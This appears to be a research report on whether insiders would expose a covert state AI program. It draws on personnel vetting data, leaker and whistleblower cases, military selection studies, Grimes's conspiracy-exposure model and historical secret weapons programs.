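The system covered about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors in fiscal 2025, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025). By mid-2026, the Performance Accountability Council reported that 78% of the people it eventually means to cover were enrolled. People in national security posts were already enrolled, and most of those not yet enrolled hold less sensitive jobs. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) divides the capability into three stages, numbered 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0. Cleared staff are at 1.5, and the council expects to move them to 2.0 in fiscal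 2028 if a delayed computer system is ready. It rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly because of such delays.

The Performance Accountability Council reported in its winter update that the system produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, a program of 500 people would get about 23 alerts a year. DCSA estimates that it now finds problems three years earlier for high-risk positions and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. One would expect roughly that gain from replacing a check every five or ten years with constant checks, and it doesn't show that the system finds a different kind of problem.

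Most continuous-vetting alerts are minor. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in one quarter and rated 92% of them low-risk, 6% medium and 2% high. Its reviews took 13 days on average, but DCSA's backlog of cases needing investigation after an alert grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. A manager at a large contractor complained that unresolved alerts had kept employees from moving to new programs. Such delays may protect secrets, but they mostly affect people who pose no threat.

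Databases of arrests and debts contain little about people's opinions of their work, so an engineer will not trigger an alert just by becoming convinced that a covert program is wrong. The older reinvestigations for Top Secret clearances included interviews with colleagues and neighbours, who might have noticed a change. The Department of Energy now reinvestigates only when it cannot resolve an alert or something an employee has reported, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. If other agencies do the same, continuous vetting could be better than the old system at finding people in financial trouble but worse at finding people with moral objections.

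Colleagues are supposed to make up for some of this. A 2017 directive from the Director of National Intelligence requires clearance holders to report their own foreign contacts and travel, as well as co-workers who show warning signs such as unexplained wealth, drug use or unwillingness to follow security rules. But information does not always reach the people who need it. At the March 2026 meeting recorded in the minutes, industry representatives complained that a policy on sharing insider-threat information between agencies and contractors had been in development for more than three years.

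Agencies also monitor computers. Executive Order 13587, which President Barack Obama signed in October 2011 after the WikiLeaks disclosures, led to requirements that agencies record what users do on classified networks. Monitoring can reveal that someone is reading or printing files their job does not require. It makes it harder to take documents that would make a disclosure credible, but someone who knows a program exists can describe it without copying anything.

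### Removing people and deterring them

The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program is a strict system that monitors people who handle nuclear weapons or control their use. Commanders review medical and personnel records, and supervisors and co-workers must report anything that casts doubt on a person's reliability. Pentagon figures show that from 1975 to 1990 the program permanently removed roughly 3% to 5% of its staff each year, for reasons that included drugs, alcohol, negligence and mental health. By comparison, the CIA revoked 0.6% of clearances in fiscal 2014.

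These removals are weak evidence about disclosure, because commanders were looking for people who might mishandle a weapon. Unlike applicants rejected at entry, the people removed already know the secret. If a program of 500 removed and replaced 4% of its staff every year, 80 more people would know the secret after four years. If removals were unrelated to willingness to disclose, the number of would-be disclosers who had ever learned the secret would rise by 16%. Removal also creates grievances. Beri and Baker found signs of a grudge in at least a third of their 30 whistleblowers, though they had less evidence on this motive than on others.

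Checks after entry must also remove a would-be discloser before that person acts. If the person had an even chance of disclosing in any year, and the checks had a one in five chance of removing them in any year, the checks would succeed first only about a quarter of the time. They would do better against a spy who steals documents for a decade than against a whistleblower who acts within months of learning something.

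Monitoring can deter disclosure without anyone being removed, because a person who expects it to identify them may stay silent for their whole career. Removal figures don't capture this effect. Deterrence is weaker against people who accept punishment or want to be identified. Only four of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers are known to have sought anonymity, though the proportion is probably higher among less famous cases. At least five of the 30 reported even though the risk of legal consequences weighed against it.

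### Four cleared people who disclosed

The best-known American leakers of recent years all had clearances, so their cases show what the filters missed.

Chelsea Manning joined the Army in 2007 at 19, received a Top Secret clearance the next year and went to Iraq as an intelligence analyst in October 2009. In early 2010 she began sending WikiLeaks military and diplomatic documents, eventually hundreds of thousands of them. She said at her trial that she wanted to start a public debate about the wars. Little in her record before she enlisted was disqualifying, although the police had come to her father's home in 2006 after an argument in which her stepmother said Manning was holding a knife. The Army had plenty of warnings after she enlisted. During training it reprimanded her for posting videos that described a secure facility. In December 2009 she overturned a table during a counselling session,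 and another soldier had to restrain her. A sergeant wrote memos about her instability but did not pass on enough to end her access, and testimony at her trial indicated that the unit was short of analysts. Her superiors treated the incidents as a matter of mental health and discipline. She lost her access only after she hit a colleague in May 2010, when WikiLeaks already had the files.

Edward Snowden had worked for the CIA, which requires a polygraph of all its staff, before he became a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA). In 2013 he gave journalists documents on surveillance programs, including PRISM, one of the cases Grimes used to estimate his leak rate. A CIA supervisor had put a critical note in his file before he left in 2009, and it apparently did not reach the NSA. The CIA and the press have disagreed about how serious the note was. A contractor reinvestigated him in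 2011, but the Wall Street Journal reported that a later government review found serious gaps in this work, including a failure to check his account of an earlier security violation. The investigators had also obtained little from anyone who knew him except his mother and his girlfriend. A hostile report by the House intelligence committee in 2016 said that he began copying files in bulk in July 2012, two weeks after managers reprimanded him over a workplace dispute. His site in Hawaii had not yet installed the NSA's newest software for detecting insiders. A more thorough reinvestigation might have delayed him, but it would probably not have revealed his objections to surveillance unless he had chosen to mention them.

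There was almost nothing for vetting to find in Reality Winner's case. She had served six years as an Air Force linguist and left with a commendation. In February 2017 she started work for an NSA contractor in Georgia, and in May she printed a classified report on Russian hacking related to the 2016 election and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. She had criticised President Trump on social media, which is lawful and common. Prosecutors later said she had searched online in 2016 to find out whether Top Secret computers detect flash drives, and had plugged one into such a computer while still in the Air Force. Nobody acted on this at the time. Monitoring did not prevent the disclosure, but it worked very well once the NSA knew the report was out. Six people had printed it, and only Winner had been in email contact with The Intercept from her work computer. The FBI had her in custody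 before the article appeared.

Of the four, Jack Teixeira is the one a stricter entry check would most clearly have stopped. His high school suspended him in 2018 after classmates heard him talk about guns and petrol bombs, and the local police refused him a firearms permit because of it. The Washington Post reported that the government knew about the suspension when it cleared him. He later cited his position of trust in the military when he reapplied for the permit. While working on computer systems at a Massachusetts Air National Guard base, he began posting classified intelligence to a Discord chat group in 2022, mostly to impress friends. Superiors caught him taking notes on intelligence that September and ordered him in October to stop looking into material unrelated to his job. He was seen doing it again in January 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that some members of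 his unit had deliberately not reported all they knew, and the service disciplined 15 people.

The Pentagon announced in October 2021 that its whole cleared workforce was enrolled in continuous vetting, so the automated checks were probably running throughout Teixeira's disclosures. But they could not detect posts in a private chat group. The definition of disclosure also matters here, because the teenagers who first read his posts could do nothing with the information, and the public did not learn of the leak until April 2023, more than a year after he began.

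In three of the four cases, the useful warnings came from people who worked with the discloser, not from databases. Many other soldiers lose their tempers, and many contractors quarrel with their managers, without ever leaking anything, so these cases don't establish that supervisors should act on every such warning. The four cases include only disclosers, so they can't be used to estimate f, which measures how many harmless people show the same warning signs.

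### When the motive arises

Spies who held clearances followed a similar pattern. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research unit, has compiled cases of Americans who spied since 1947. Katherine Herbig, who wrote several of its studies, found that few had taken a job in order to spy. The time between joining and spying varied widely. Montes had agreed to help Cuba before the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her in 1985. Robert Hanssen began selling secrets to Moscow about three years after joining the FBI, John Walker about 12 years after joining the Navy, and Ames 23 years after joining the CIA. These times vary too much for an average to be useful, and spies who were never caught might have a different pattern.

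Entry vetting can detect only signs that are present when people apply, which limits s. If 30% of would-be disclosers show some sign at that point and investigators catch 80% of those, overall sensitivity is only 0.24, and at an f of 0.1 the screen leaves 84% of the original share of disclosers. Even perfect investigators would reach only 0.30, well short of the 0.91 needed for a tenfold cut, because the other 70% would show no sign.

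Even a state that examines people's beliefs, as China does, has to guess how they will react to a program they have not heard of. Winner's case shows the difficulty, since the Air Force cleared her years before the events in the report she leaked. Investigators would face the same difficulty with a covert AI program if they vetted its staff before the agreement it violated existed.

### What thirty whistleblowers can and cannot show

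Beri and Baker's 30 cases fit poorly with vetting criteria that concentrate on debts, crime and foreign ties, because at least 87% of the people involved acted partly for moral reasons. Of the cases, 43% took place in government, 53% in companies and one at a non-profit. Six came from intelligence, where almost everyone would have been vetted, and three of those were at the NSA. The sample includes Manning and Winner.

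Whistleblowers and reporters both have reasons to make the motives for disclosure sound noble, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and left a field blank when the evidence was thin. Morality seems to have been the only motive for at least 7% of their sample, and for most of the rest it was mixed with others. Money was probably the only motive in at most one case. A separate study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers found that their top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though the law entitled them to a share of any money recovered.

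Half of the 30 first raised the matter inside their own organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. An agency that listened to early complaints might therefore prevent some disclosures that no background check could. However, a state determined to continue a covert program could offer the people complaining little except reassurance.

The sample cannot give a disclosure rate because it includes only people who disclosed, and a rate requires a count of everyone who could have disclosed. Adding more famous cases would make the percentages more precise but would not supply that count.

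The list also can't show whether vetted people disclose less often than others. Government accounts for about one in seven American jobs but 43% of the cases. That gap could mean that public employees are unusually likely to blow the whistle, that journalists find government secrets more interesting, or that officials see more wrongdoing worth reporting. The 87% describes only people who became known as whistleblowers, and adding recruited spies, many of whom took money, would lower it.

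Researchers cannot estimate a rate without knowing how many people learned of similar wrongdoing and kept quiet. Beri and Baker looked for such people among the whistleblowers' colleagues but found the information too sparse and imprecise to publish.

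## Staffing a program with officials and soldiers

A state can staff a covert program from its own ministries, defence institutes and armed forces, where superiors have watched people work for years. This should make up for some of the weakness of entry vetting, because a service record is evidence of how a person handles secrets and orders. Staff chosen this way may also be less inclined to disclose, if the people who join the state and stay tend to value loyalty and authority.

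The four leakers in the previous section all had some military experience. Manning, Winner and Teixeira served in uniform, and Snowden spent a few months in Army training in 2004. Military service therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will keep secrets. But it is common among people with clearances, so these cases aren't evidence that soldiers disclose more than others.

### Attraction, selection and attrition

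The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that the people in an organisation make it what it is. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, describe his model as a cycle. People are drawn to organisations whose members resemble them, the organisations pick recruits who resemble existing staff, and those who don't fit leave, so the staff grow more alike over time.

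Applied to an army, the model implies that people who dislike hierarchy mostly don't try to enlist, that recruiters turn away some of those who do, and that many of the rest leave when their first contract ends. A state looking for people with ten years' service chooses from those who remain after all three stages. But attrition, like removal, reduces disclosure only if the misfits leave before they learn the secret.

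Evidence for the first stage is mixed. *Do People Make the Place?*, an early test of the model, asked people to choose between job offers from two organisations. The groups who chose each organisation differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured, which gave the model only weak support.

A much larger body of data concerns the police. Reny, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Late adolescents entering college intending a career as police officers*, analysed a survey of more than 13 million American students from 1967 to 2010. The students answered before their first classes, so neither college nor police training had influenced them. The 108,400 who expected to become police officers were less tolerant of protest and dissent than their peers, and more supportive of military spending and the death penalty.

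The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations where they were statistically significant and in the expected direction. At that size, a randomly chosen future officer would hold a more conservative view than a randomly chosen peer about 53% of the time. The average gap was 41% to 50% as large as the gaps between serving officers and the public in two other studies. Choice of career may therefore account for nearly half of the difference between officers and the public, though the studies asked different questions and many of the students presumably never joined the police.

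### Choosing the army and being changed by it

Separating selection from socialization requires measuring people before they join. Germany was a good place to do this because, until 2011, it required young men to do military service but let conscientious objectors do civilian service instead. For *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (2012), Joshua Jackson and colleagues tested male German students near the end of high school, before anyone had served, and followed some of them for six years.

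*Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2015) reports that people who later joined the army already scored 0.29 standard deviations lower on agreeableness, the tendency to be warm and considerate. They were also slightly less anxious (by 0.14 standard deviations) and less open to new experience (by 0.15).

To find the effect of service itself, Jackson's team matched 241 recruits with 628 civilians who had similar personalities beforehand (Fradera, 2012, *Be all you can be*). Two years later both groups had become more agreeable, as young adults generally do, but the soldiers had gained 0.21 standard deviations and the civilians 0.32. Choosing the army was associated with a gap of 0.29 standard deviations in agreeableness, and nine months of service with a further gap of about 0.11. The researchers still found lower agreeableness among the former soldiers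 five years after training.

Later studies agree more on how soldiers differ before service than on how service changes them. Schult and Sparfeldt used a national household survey to compare 55 men who did military service with 74 who did civilian service. Before service, the future soldiers were less agreeable by 0.33 standard deviations, close to the earlier study's gap. They did not find that military service held back agreeableness, but 129 men are too few to rule out an effect as small as 0.11.

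*Personality Change Through Military Training in Switzerland* (Heitz, Annen and Bleidorn) followed 1,191 soldiers and 441 civilians during and after the soldiers' 18-week basic training. The soldiers were more conscientious and less open-minded than the civilians from the start. During training, their conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion and self-esteem increased more than the civilians' did, and the two groups changed at similar rates afterwards. The smallest of the four assessments included only 288 of the original 1,632 people, so the evidence on changes after training is weaker.

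These findings are hard to apply to a covert program. According to Time, Jackson and colleagues warned that selection might differ in countries without conscription. A volunteer army may attract more distinctive people. But the German soldiers were compared with people who had gone through a burdensome procedure to avoid bearing arms, so the gap between soldiers and ordinary job-seekers could be smaller than 0.29.

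It is also unclear whether any of these traits affects disclosure. A less agreeable person may care less about the people a program endangers, but may also be more willing to fall out with colleagues over it. A conscientious officer may be stricter about both keeping secrets and obeying a treaty.

*Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question by testing how soldiers respond to a harmful order. Over many rounds, an experimenter told 53 Belgian officer cadets and 56 civilians to give electric shocks to another person's hand. Participants earned five cents for each shock, and the experimenter had told them they were free to refuse. In one of two sessions, 62% of the cadets and 75% of the civilians refused at least a tenth of the orders to give a shock. In the other session, the figures were 66% and 71%.

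The cadets were more obedient, but all of them refused at least once, and six refused more than 90% of the time. They were in their third or fourth year at the military academy, so the experiment can't separate the kind of person who becomes an officer from the effect of officer training. Refusing an order with the experimenter's permission is also much easier than exposing a state program.

### Loyalty against fairness

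Research on whistleblowing gives a more direct reason to expect loyal people to keep quiet. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) argue in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* that reporting a colleague serves fairness at the expense of loyalty. They tested this in five small online studies.

In the first study, 83 people said how likely they would be to report seven offences, from stealing a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Those who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report, with a correlation of 0.28, accounting for about 8% of the variation between people. In two further studies, participants wrote short essays on why one value matters more than the other. Those who argued for fairness were then more willing to report than those who argued for loyalty, by 0.47 standard deviations in one study and 0.36 in the other.

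Another study asked 135 people to recall a time when they had reported someone or chosen not to. Those who had reported mostly cited fairness, while those who had kept quiet mostly cited loyalty. The last study measured behaviour by showing participants poor work that they believed another online worker had done and letting them recommend barring that person from future studies. Writing about fairness beforehand made them harsher by 0.37 standard deviations.

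The essays changed people's willingness to report friends and relatives but made no clear difference for strangers. If the same is true of secret programs, loyalty should do more to prevent disclosure in a small team whose members know each other well than in a large program where the people responsible are distant officials.

Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, then tested the idea on people who had seen real wrongdoing. They used a 2010 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects the rights of US federal employees. Of the 42,020 respondents, 3,770 said they had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. Of these, 1,764 reported it to someone who could act, and 1,312 told nobody. Most of the rest told only friends, family or co-workers, and the researchers left them out.

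Two moral attitudes helped predict who reported, even after the researchers accounted for 12 other factors such as job satisfaction and fear of reprisal. Each additional point on a scale of concern for others multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32, while each additional point on a scale of concern about loyalty multiplied them by 0.88. Fear of reprisal predicted what people said they would do in a hypothetical case but not what they had done.

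These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a state could gain by choosing loyal staff. In the analysis, 57% of people had reported. If a recruiter could find staff who scored a full point higher on loyalty and a full point lower on concern for others, about one standard deviation on each scale, the odds of reporting would fall by a third and the share reporting would fall to about 47%. If the staff differed by only 0.3 points on each scale, closer to the gaps in the German studies, the share would be about 54%. Disclosure from a secret program is much rarer than reporting waste, and for rare events the odds and the rate change by nearly the same proportion. If the survey's results carry over to secret programs, the larger shift would therefore cut p by about a third and the smaller one by about 12%.

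There are good reasons to doubt that the findings carry over exactly. About 60% of the cases involved waste, and the people who had reported may have described their values in ways that justified their decision. In a follow-up, 150 online workers answered the questions about values before they knew that the survey concerned whistleblowing. The same two attitudes predicted what they said they would do, but the follow-up measured only intentions. The loyalty effect in the federal data also weakened when the researchers accounted for how often the wrongdoing occurred and how much it cost.

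Only 359 of the 3,770 employees reported to anyone beyond their supervisors and their agency's inspector general, and 272 of those had also reported internally. The outside recipients were American bodies such as Congress, the police, unions and the press. Neither loyalty nor concern for others predicted whether employees went outside. They were more likely to stay with internal channels if they thought their agency was fair and if it had taught them how to report. A well-run agency might therefore keep complaints from reaching a foreign verifier even if its staff were not unusually loyal.

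The survey also measured loyalty narrowly, asking whether people would worry about getting someone into trouble, harming the agency's reputation or seeming disloyal to co-workers. Soldiers and officials may feel stronger loyalty to their country, their profession or the law. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often choose between loyalties, and that thinking of the larger groups they belong to may make them more willing to report. The oath to the Constitution could be one such larger loyalty.

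### The public service motive

People also work for the state because they want to serve the public, and this motive seems to work against secrecy. Using earlier data from the same board, Brewer and Selden (1998) found that federal whistleblowers acted out of concern for the public interest. The whistleblowers performed well, tended to work in high-performing groups, and were committed to their jobs and satisfied with them, so a supervisor looking for disaffected employees would probably have missed them.

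The later survey supports this finding. Its scale of concern for others had the largest effect of all 14 factors on actual reporting, larger than that of loyalty. The scale partly measures public service motivation, because three of its five statements are about serving the public or making a difference in society.

A state that staffs a secret program with its own officials gets more people with a motive to keep quiet, but also more with a motive to report. The available studies don't show which effect is larger. The balance probably varies with the service, because an infantry regiment and a public health agency attract different people. It also depends on whether staff believe the program protects the public. A person who joined to defend the country may be especially unlikely to turn against a program that leaders present as essential to national survival, and especially angry to learn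 that those leaders lied.

### My Lai and Abu Ghraib

Two of the best-known military whistleblowers show how loyalty can delay a report without preventing it.

On 16 March 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians in and around the village of My Lai. The helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson reported what he had seen to his commander when he got back to base. The report went up to Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, who had led the operation, and he took no action. According to ABA Journal's *Sept. 5, 1969*, a second inquiry concluded in a two-page memo that artillery and gunships had probably killed 20 civilians.

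Ronald Ridenhour, a soldier who was not at My Lai, heard about the massacre in late April 1968 from a friend who was there. He was sceptical at first. According to The Ridenhour Prizes, an award organisation named after him, he sought out other witnesses while still in Vietnam. He wrote to the government on 29 March 1969, after leaving the Army. His letter, about 2,000 words long according to Time, gave the location of the village.

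Ridenhour sent copies to President Richard Nixon, 23 members of Congress, the secretaries of state and defence, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A member of the Army inspector general's office at the time recalled in American Heritage that General William Westmoreland had forwarded a copy with orders to investigate. In September the Army charged Lieutenant William Calley with the deaths of 109 people, and the press reported the massacre in detail that November.

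Joseph Darby, a 24-year-old Army reservist, reported the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq after finding photographs of it on computer disks he got from Charles Graner, one of the guards responsible. "It was a tough decision because these people were my friends," he told a military hearing, according to CBS News' *'Moral Call' Led GI Whistleblower*. The Associated Press (2004) reported that Darby testified he had agonised for a month before turning in two disks.

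The length of the delay is uncertain. Darby told the hearing that Graner gave him the disks at the beginning of December 2003, but Fox News' *Whistleblower in Abu Ghraib Case Feared Revenge* says he found the photographs in January 2004. He reported them in the middle of that month, so on that account he had only days to decide. He first went to the Army's criminal investigators anonymously, and they soon worked out who he was. Associated Press' *Prisoner-abuse whistleblower likes to help others, relative says* says he later gave a sworn statement. The public learned of the abuse in late April, when CBS broadcast some of the photographs.

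Darby's report does not count as a disclosure here because he gave his evidence to the Army, but Ridenhour's does because he wrote to members of Congress, who were outside the chain of command and could press for an inquiry. Neither man contacted a foreign government. Both trusted at least some American institutions to act, but a soldier who followed Ridenhour's example over a covert AI program might be writing to the officials who had ordered it.

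My Lai also shows that a count of insiders can miss the person who discloses the secret. Many soldiers had seen the killing, but the letter that led to charges came from a man who had only heard about it. Counting only the people present would have left him out of N. He had no documents either, but he named witnesses and a place that investigators could check.

Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and both involved victims whom soldiers had seen or could see in photographs. An AI program that breaks an agreement may harm nobody for years, so its staff would weigh their colleagues' interests against a risk that many of them might dispute.

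### The cost in talent

The main drawback of staffing a program with officials and soldiers is that most leading AI researchers are neither. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the government probably could not complete background checks on many of the people it would want to hire for an American AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. By the think tank MacroPolo's count, nearly half of the world's top-tier AI researchers (roughly the top 20%) come from China, based on where they took their first degree. Among those working at American institutions in 2022, 38% came from China and 37% from the United States.

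Where researchers earned their first degree doesn't reliably show their citizenship, and some of those researchers have since become Americans. They could apply for a clearance, but adjudicators would ask about relatives in China. The Manhattan Project faced a similar choice and cleared some scientists despite security officers' objections.

Losing these people would also make vetting less effective. Suppose a country has 2,000 researchers good enough for a program, half would accept a place, and the program needs 200. If all the willing researchers could get a clearance, investigators could take the best-scoring fifth. With the weak screen from the previous section, this would cut the share of would-be disclosers by 42%. If only 40% could get a clearance, the program would have to accept half of its 400 candidates, and the cut would be 28%. The exclusion would still keep out some recruited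 spies.

Strict conditions would shrink the pool further. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a startup than move to rural North Dakota. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI models, replied that the strictest security need apply only to the small groups who work directly with a frontier model's weights, the numbers that training produces. That would help a project whose main risk is theft. In a covert program, the existence of the work is secret, so anyone who knows about it could disclose it, even without access to the weights.

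China might give up less talent by excluding people with foreign experience. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied the careers of about 200 researchers behind the main papers of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. A Chinese program could therefore turn away everyone with foreign experience and still have a strong group to choose from, before any political review. But DeepSeek is a private company, and the study doesn't show how many of its researchers would accept secret state work or keep quiet about it.

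China has also restricted travel by people in commercial AI. In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they would reveal confidential information. The Information, a technology news site, reported the same month that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. A year later the Financial Times reported that China had stopped two founders of Manus, an AI agent company, from leaving while officials reviewed its sale to Meta.

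Like Russia's travel bans for clearance holders, these limits reduce the opportunity to disclose but not the wish to. The asylum that Scher and colleagues propose is also of little use to someone who cannot leave the country. Because the reported cases involve commercial staff, a travel ban is weak evidence that someone works on a secret program. Employees of a Chinese AI company may already live under some of the controls that an analyst would otherwise expect only in a covert program.

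## Disclosure rates in past secret programs

One way to estimate p is to count the disclosures and person-years in secret programs that have since become public. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used this method to test whether large hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret.

### Grimes's estimate

Grimes treats exposure as a rare, random event. He starts from the chance that at least one of N people gives the secret away in a given year, φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. The chance of exposure within t years is then

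L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

For a program of a few thousand people or fewer, this formula gives almost the same answer as the earlier one, because φ is very close to pN. For huge groups it underestimates the risk of exposure, since φ can never exceed one exposure a year. Grimes calculates that a hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. The earlier formula gives 1.8 years.

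Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders exposed: PRISM, the NSA surveillance program that Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis; and the FBI crime laboratory's misleading forensic evidence. He could not know how likely each exposure had been, so he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each scandal came out, and solved for p.

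| Case | People counted | Source of the count | Years | Minimum p, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | all NSA staff | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | present-day officers of the whole Public Health Service | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | present-day FBI forensic staff | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest figure, about four in a million, for his main results. At that rate, a program of 500 people has a 0.8% chance of exposure in four years. At the FBI rate, which is 60 times higher, the chance is 39%. His p also includes accidental leaks, so it is slightly broader than the disclosure rate defined here.

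### Which way the errors run

Grimes's head counts are too high, which makes his estimates of p too low. He counted the entire NSA while accepting that far fewer people would have known about PRISM. For Tuskegee he counted the whole Public Health Service, although the study belonged mainly to its much smaller venereal disease division. He chose high counts deliberately, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. Only 28 FBI agents worked on the hair analysis at the centre of the forensic scandal, and using 28 instead of his 500 raises the estimate for that case from 245 in a million to about 4,400 in a million.

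The philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes a related objection in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), drawing on work by a fellow philosopher, M Dentith. Many people who work for a conspiracy don't know what they are part of, so they have nothing to disclose, and counting them also makes p too low. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals and deceived only the patients, so the 25 years before the scandal broke don't show that thousands of people kept a secret.

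Dentith also points out that none of the three people who exposed these scandals had taken part in the wrongdoing. Hagen replies that all three worked inside the institutions concerned, which made them more likely than outsiders to find out. They also count as insiders here, because they learned of the wrongdoing through their work. But the objection shows the risk of counting only the participants, which would leave out people like Snowden and make p too high.

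The most serious error is that Grimes used only secrets that came out, which makes p too high by an unknown amount because nobody knows how many did not. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to thinking that all toupees look bad because the good ones go unnoticed. The size of the error depends on m, the expected number of disclosures from a program. The chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − e^(−m), so an analyst who studies only exposed programs will, on average, overestimate their rate by a factor of 1/(1 − e^(−m)). The average estimate is about 1.6 times the true rate if m is 1, and more than ten times if m is 0.1. The error is therefore worst for small, short programs, the kind a careful state would prefer.

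Grimes accepts that his sample may make p too high, but he thinks his generous head counts more than offset this. He also says that even small conspiracies, such as Watergate, have been exposed quickly. But because Watergate was exposed, it can't show how small conspiracies usually end.

The journalist Martin Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, pointed out an error in Grimes's original curves for a shrinking group. The chance that a secret had already come out fell as the people who knew it died, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) replaced the formula in *Correction*. The error did not affect his estimates of p, which assume a constant number of people.

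### Five programs with vetted staff

The five programs below are more useful than Grimes's cases, none of which closely resembles a hidden weapons program. Each of the five hid its work for years and chose its staff for secrecy. The head counts are rough estimates of how many people understood the purpose of the work, except the NSA's, which comes from a list the agency kept.

| Program | People who knew | Period | Vetting | Known disclosures | Recipient | Public? |
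|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | about 5,000 | 1942–45 | background checks, relaxed for scarce scientists | 8 spies | Soviet Union | no; some names came out only decades later |
| Soviet biological weapons | perhaps 2,000 | 1975–89 | KGB checks, Party approval for senior posts | Pasechnik (Alibek followed in 1992) | Britain (Alibek: United States) | not for several years |
| Dimona, Israel | 150 or more | 1966–86 | security service checks | Vanunu | *The Sunday Times* | yes |
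| South African bomb | 100, rising to 300 | 1980–93 | security checks, South African-born citizens only | none known | none | the state announced it in 1993 |
| NSA warrantless surveillance | 190, rising to about 2,400 | 2001–05 | case-by-case approval and a security check | at least one | *The New York Times* | yes, after about 18 months |

### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet biological weapons program is the closest precedent for a covert AI program, because the state signed a treaty, broke it on a huge scale, and relied on vetted people to hide the breach. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in March 1975. According to *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006), Soviet leaders decided in 1971 and 1972 to expand their existing program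 substantially. The Defence Ministry directed it, but much of the research took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the people who knew what the work was for. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* says Biopreparat's secret laboratories employed several thousand scientists and technicians. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later estimated that the whole program employed about 60,000 people. The table's estimate of 2,000 insiders is based on the Federation of American Scientists' count of 1,000 to 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens. The true number of insiders could be several times higher or lower.

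Zilinskas found that most of the staff did not know the purpose of their work, because the state gave each secret activity a cover story, which officials called a "legend". The open story about Biopreparat was that it made medicines. If a local official became curious about one of its institutes, the staff would say that the work was secret because it was defensive. The Soviet Union did have a biological defence program, which the convention allows, so this second story was hard to disprove. A worker who saw through the first story could still believe that the work was legal.

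Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes the *nomenklatura*, a list of posts that nobody could fill without a Party committee's approval. Even laboratory heads needed the approval of a regional committee, and the Central Committee secretariat in Moscow approved institute directors. By the 1970s some scientific posts no longer required Party membership, but the system still worked in much the same way.

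The Soviet state also gave its scientists a reason to keep quiet. All the scientists Zilinskas and a colleague interviewed had to attend briefings where KGB officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969. Some of the scientists found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism, but they had few ways to check the claim. A state running a covert AI program could make the same claim about its rivals, and its staff would have similar difficulty checking it.

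Other governments suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention long before they could prove it. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak occurred in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. The CIA attributed it to weapons research, and the Soviet government attributed it to tainted meat. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who had defected in 1978, wrote in his 1985 memoir that the military had insisted on keeping its biological weapons despite the convention. He had not worked in the program and brought no technical evidence. Neither the outbreak nor his account led to an inspection.

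The first defector from the program itself was Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. During a visit to France in 1989, he walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) dates the defection to late October, while Zilinskas's later study gives March. On Hoffman's date, the program had stayed secret for fourteen and a half years after the convention came into force. Pasechnik's post needed approval from the top of the Party, so he had passed a stricter check than most of the people below him. Unlike many of them, he was also allowed to travel to the West.

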